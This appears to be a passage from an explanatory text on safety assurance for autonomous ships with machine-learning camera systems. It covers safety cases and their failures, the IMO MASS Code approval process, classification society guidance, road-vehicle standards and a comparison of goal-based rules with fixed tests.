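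These cases show that different teams can follow the method and that it helps them ask useful questions. None of them compares the accident rates of systems built with and without AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues describe the results as some evidence that the method is applicable, mostly to supervised learning, and say further case studies are under way. They still regard it as an open question how to set precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the data from a safety point of view.

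### How a safety case can go wrong

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft type, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. BAE Systems had left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". He found that people had treated the work as a paperwork exercise because they assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

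The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the format encourages this kind of mistake. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to show confirmation bias, looking for evidence that supports the claim and explaining away the rest. The ship's team might run 5,000 simulated encounters, find two collisions, and attribute both to errors in the simulator. Leveson recommends that engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe, as hazard analysis does.

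Supporters have changed the method in response. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. In Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, developers record "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and answer each one. For the camera network, one defeater would be that it recognises kayaks by the shoreline behind them. The team could answer it by testing the network with several hundred kayaks on open water. An independent reviewer should write some of the defeaters, since the developers are likely to think of the ones they have already dealt with.

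Some researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence a whole case deserves. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident in each of the ship's five claims. If the doubts are independent, the confidence that all five are true is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If a safety argument depends on five claims, each held with 95 percent confidence, confidence in the whole argument is 75 percent if the doubts never overlap and 95 percent if they always occur together. The assessor rarely knows which applies. The 95 percent figure is often a matter of judgement, and the calculation omits any claim that nobody thought of. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed a range of techniques for quantifying confidence in 2017 and showed that they could give implausible results. They advised against relying on these techniques for approval decisions without further validation.

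A confidence figure can still be useful for a single claim. The confidence that the network misses fewer than 5 percent of boats is calculated from counts of boats, and an assessor can repeat the calculation. Combining that figure with a judgement about the remote operator's alertness gives a total that looks more exact than it is.

### Taking the ship through the MASS Code

Under IMO's MASS Code, the submitter (whoever seeks approval for the ship, such as the builder or owner) assembles something similar to an assurance case, although the Code does not use that term. The process has five steps, which can overlap.

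**1. Preliminary design development.** The submitter writes a concept of operations, which describes what the ship will do, where, and with what help from people. A high-level risk assessment identifies the functions that matter most for safety. For this ship, the concept would state that the cameras detect small craft, that the navigation system can turn the ship without human approval, and that an operator ashore can take over. The submitter also proposes an approval basis, a document that sets out the requirements the ship must meet.

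**2. Preliminary design approval.** A detailed risk assessment must now consider both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, which would include heavy rain that weakens both cameras and radar. The number of independent layers of protection should be proportional to the risk. The submitter also lists where the ship departs from existing rules and shows how people and machines divide tasks in normal conditions and emergencies.

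The most important document at this stage may be the verification and validation plan, which describes how the submitter will check each autonomous function. It should cover the high-risk functions, their operating limits, their reactions to faults and the fallback states. It should also cover incorrect and unexpected inputs, including their order and timing. For the cameras, these could include a frozen picture, images arriving two seconds late, or spray across the lens as a kayak appears. The tests must not create new hazards.

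**3. Testing.** The Code describes a sequence of simulation, component tests, integration tests and whole-system tests, with remote operators taking part in realistic situations. It recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale trial, but states that simulation-based testing "should not replace full-scale testing". This rule guards against errors in the simulator. But the team can't safely send a cargo ship towards real kayakers, so its full-scale trials will probably use unoccupied boats and cover far fewer encounters than the simulations.

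The ship has to go to sea for these trials before it has full approval. The flag state can therefore issue a provisional certificate, limited to a stated area and period, once the individual systems have passed their tests and the flag state has accepted any simulation results. The ship should also have extra protection during the trials, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. For example, an officer could be on the bridge, ready to take over.

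**4. Final approval.** The submitter summarises why the ship is equivalent to one that follows the existing rules, and links each result to the relevant item in the plan. After a survey, the flag state or an organisation it recognises issues the certificate. An attached record lists the ship's limitations, its fallback states and the remote operations centres that may control it.

**5. Operation.** Approval can lapse or need renewing. A software update that may affect the system's compatibility, security or stability can trigger an additional survey. If a change alters the concept of operations, the submitter has to repeat the affected parts of the risk assessment. Moving from the fjords to the strait would be such a change, because the operational envelope includes the geographic area and the traffic. The certificate also becomes invalid if the ship changes flag, and the new flag state has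 to satisfy itself that the ship complies.

The rules for retraining the camera network are less clear. The Code calls for a new review of the concept of operations after software changes but does not specify how many of the old tests the team must repeat. A cautious flag state would treat new weights as a new component, for the reasons given earlier about operating records.

The designers must assess the risks of each fallback state, and testers must be able to try it out. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time in normal operation. In open water these might be holding position and slowing down under remote control, but the narrow channel would need different ones.

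A human master is responsible for the ship at all times and must be able to intervene, though the master may be ashore if nobody is on board. The override must be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. It protects against visibly bad navigation decisions. It helps less when the system misses a kayak, because the operator may be watching a screen that doesn't mark the kayak.

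### How safe is a conventional ship?

The benchmark throughout the MASS Code is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. This is appealing because people already accept the risk from crewed ships, and an authority doesn't have to decide from scratch how many collisions are tolerable.

But the Code gives no figure for that level, and the submitter must agree on evaluation criteria with the flag state. The earlier example used an invented rate of one collision with a small craft in 1,000 ship-years. A year of trials without such a collision would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above about three a year, which is about 3,000 times the invented rate. The trials can reveal serious faults, but the claim of equivalence must rest mainly on other evidence.

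The comparison also depends on which conventional ship the authority uses. A tired officer alone on the bridge is an easier standard to beat than two alert officers with a lookout. Even if overall safety is equal, the risk could shift to different people. A ship without a crew cannot injure its own crew in a collision, so it could have fewer total casualties even if it hit more kayaks. The top claim in the example avoids this problem because it is specifically about small craft.

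The rules on collision avoidance are equally general. The ship must be able to follow the COLREGs, its changes of course and speed should be "timely", and avoiding one danger should not create another intolerable one. A flag state could use the 130-second deadline from the formal rules described earlier, choose a different one, or rely on a panel of experienced mariners.

### Where machine learning fits in the Code

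The Code does not mention machine learning or artificial intelligence, although IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes the ships as "AI-enabled". One of the Code's stated principles is neutrality between technologies, so the camera network falls under the same eight software principles as hand-written code: proportionality, reliability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, accountability, robustness, controllability, and the avoidance of unintended bias.

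Several of these requirements suit a learned component well. For example, software should have a well-defined ODD, and developers should test its robustness throughout its life. The requirement that software be explainable "for all decision-making processes" is harder to apply. A strict reading would exclude a network with 20 million weights, because nobody can fully explain why it missed a particular kayak. But the purpose given in the same paragraph is to ensure that relevant staff understand the technology appropriately and can audit its data sources and design. Good training records could do much to achieve that. Two flag states could therefore reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same network.

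The Code's definition of failure also fits neural networks poorly. It defines failure as the loss of an item's ability to perform its specified function, but a network can miss a kayak without having lost any ability. A submitter could classify missed boats as "systemic failure", the Code's category for inherent deficiencies and unforeseen interactions in a system's structure. A risk assessment that lists only broken cameras and crashed processors will leave out the main hazard.

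Because the Code is neutral, it won't go out of date when developers replace one kind of network with another, and nobody can avoid scrutiny by arguing about whether a program counts as AI. But neutrality also means that nothing in the Code prompts an inexperienced authority to ask about training data, distribution shift or the choice between 20 candidate networks.

### From guidance to binding rules

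The Code will probably change before it becomes binding. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee planned to begin work in December 2026 on a framework for an experience-building phase, in which governments and companies will report how the Code works in practice. IMO is due to start drafting a mandatory version in 2028. It expects to adopt that version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

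DNV notes that IMO can adopt the mandatory code without completing the experience-building phase, and that the committee may need to revisit the 2032 date. If few autonomous ships are in service by 2028, the drafters will have little experience to learn from. The present Code requires ships to keep their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. Reports to IMO would be far more useful if they included every close pass and every operator takeover than if they listed only collisions, of which there may be very few.

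### What classification societies add

Bureau Veritas' guidance note NI692 gives surveyors more detail on learned components. It lists 18 items of documentation for the developer and operator to submit. By a rough count, three of them mainly report how the system behaves: the evaluation of the model, the validation of the complete machine-learning system, and monitoring in service. The other 15 cover topics such as the system's purpose, risks, data, design and maintenance.

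The evaluation covers performance, robustness and other properties, and the developer must justify each metric and pass mark. Validation includes real-world trials, attempts to stop or override the system, and tests under expected and unexpected conditions. In one example, the operator's commands must take effect within a second, and the slowest takes 0.95 seconds.

However, the developer proposes the pass marks. In the note's worked example, they are an accuracy of 0.90 on ordinary images and 0.80 on images unlike the training data. These figures are only illustrative, but a network that just met the first could miss too many boats for the ship in this text, which has to find 95 percent of them. The classification society can reject the limits for performance in service if they are too lax, and the note suggests that the society might not accept an error rate of 0.3.

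Measuring an error rate in service is difficult. The note's sample log records an average error rate of 6.4 percent during an hour of heavy rain. Calculating that figure requires knowing the right answers, and a ship at sea has no hand-drawn boxes to compare its detections with. Radar, transponders or a person checking recordings could supply some of the answers, but they would miss some of the kayaks that the system misses.

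NI692 also does not cover integrating a machine-learning system into a larger one. It includes a check that the network is compatible with the rest of the ship, but the simulated crossing encounter, in which every component met its specification, would need a separate assessment.

ABS's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) start from the function instead of the technology. A ship with a permanently installed autonomous function must meet them and receives a notation such as AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP2, RO2), which means that operators on board and ashore periodically supervise autonomous navigation. The level of supervision and the consequences of failure determine the risk category. The requirements combine goals with prescriptive rules and include tests of individual systems, integration tests before installation, and tests on board. ABS considers fully autonomous,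 unmanned vessels case by case, so the ship in the example could not rely on the standard route.

In 2024, DNV introduced its own notation, AROS, for autonomous and remotely operated ships. It covers navigation, engineering, operational functions and safety separately, and distinguishes remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. A ship can therefore have supervised autonomy for navigation while a crew runs the engines. DNV addresses learned components separately, in a 2023 recommended practice on the assurance of AI-enabled systems. The practice resembles an assurance case in that developers support claims about the system with evidence. Lloyd's Register published a goal-based code for unmanned marine systems in 2017, under which designers propose how to meet stated performance requirements.

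All four societies want both records and tests, but the balance differs. The documents in NI692 are mostly records about one learned component, while the ABS tests concern a function of the whole ship. Ideally, a team would satisfy both, because the records can reveal that a voyage appears in both the training and test data, and the tests can reveal that the ship turns too late.

Some approvals already exist. In the early 2020s, ABS gave the Singapore harbour tug *Maju 510* a notation for autonomous and remote-control navigation. This shows that a classification society can take a real vessel through such a process, but it does not establish how often the system misses small craft. A tug working in one well-known harbour with people close by is also an easier case than an unmanned cargo ship.

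### What road vehicles do differently

Car makers have standards that deal with machine learning more directly. UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to write a safety case and have an independent assessor check it. It also has long lists of things developers might forget, which addresses one weakness of safety cases, but it sets no pass mark for a road test. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument about them. Paterson and colleagues cite it as industry guidance that AMLAS has supported.

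UN rules also include fixed tests. Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, originally at up to 60 km/h. If a slower vehicle cuts in ahead, the car must avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision at that moment is more than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed. The rule applies if the other vehicle keeps a steady speed and has been visibly moving across for at least 0.72 seconds. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. Any laboratory can stage this and get a yes or a no. A car braking at a constant 6 m/s² needs a gap of v² / (2 × 6 m/s²) to shed the speed difference. The first term is that distance divided by v, and the second allows for a delay before full braking. Nobody has agreed on a comparable formula for a ship and a kayak.

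The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a much broader regulation covering automated driving systems in general. The draft combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and reports from vehicles in service, rather than setting a formula for every situation. Regulators were therefore moving towards assurance cases as the range of situations widened, while keeping some physical tests of their own.

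### Common goals or common tests

Ship regulators face the same choice with less experience. Under a goal-based approach like the MASS Code's, the authority states what the ship must achieve and the submitter proposes how to show it. This suits fast-changing technology. A fixed test for camera networks written in 2020 could be irrelevant to a ship that uses a different kind of sensor, and a test from the fjords would not cover the strait's fishing boats. Developers can also tune a system to a fixed test's known scenarios, as noted in the discussion of audits.

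The main argument for fixed tests is fairness. Shipowners can choose their flag, and much of the MASS Code lets the national authority decide what is sufficient. If one authority wants 38,000 test boats and another accepts 2,000, some owners will register with the second. Smaller authorities may also have no one who can judge an argument about distribution shift, but they can check whether a ship passed a test. Kayakers also have an interest in every ship near them meeting the same standard, whatever its flag.

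Assessors could resolve part of the disagreement by keeping the pass standard fixed and testing each ship on new encounters. Suppose they draw 300 encounters per ship from an agreed operational profile, run them in a validated simulator, and allow no failures. A ship that fails in 1 percent of encounters would pass only 5 percent of the time. Developers could not know the encounters in advance, and ships with the same failure rate would have the same chance of passing.

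The method would have drawbacks. A much better ship, failing in only one encounter in 1,000, would still be rejected by chance about 26 percent of the time. Assessors could reduce this by running more encounters and allowing a few failures, but letting rejected applicants retake the test repeatedly would make it easier to pass. Each route would also need an agreed profile, and 300 encounters are far too few to demonstrate the safety of a conventional ship. A test like this could set a common minimum, with the assurance case covering the rest.

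Hull rules already combine the two approaches. IMO sets goals for the construction of bulk carriers and oil tankers, classification societies write detailed rules to meet them, and IMO's auditors check the rules against the goals. In May 2026, IMO confirmed that the rules of all twelve IACS members and two other societies still meet the goals. A designer can therefore use the detailed rules to calculate the required plate thickness, without having to argue about what makes a ship safe.

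For autonomous ships, the MASS Code sets the goals, and classification societies have begun to write requirements for meeting them. The societies do not yet share a pass mark for detecting small craft. To agree on one, they would need data that few of them have, such as how often crewed ships pass too close to kayaks and how well different camera networks perform on the same boats. The experience-building phase could provide some of this data if governments ask for it at the start.
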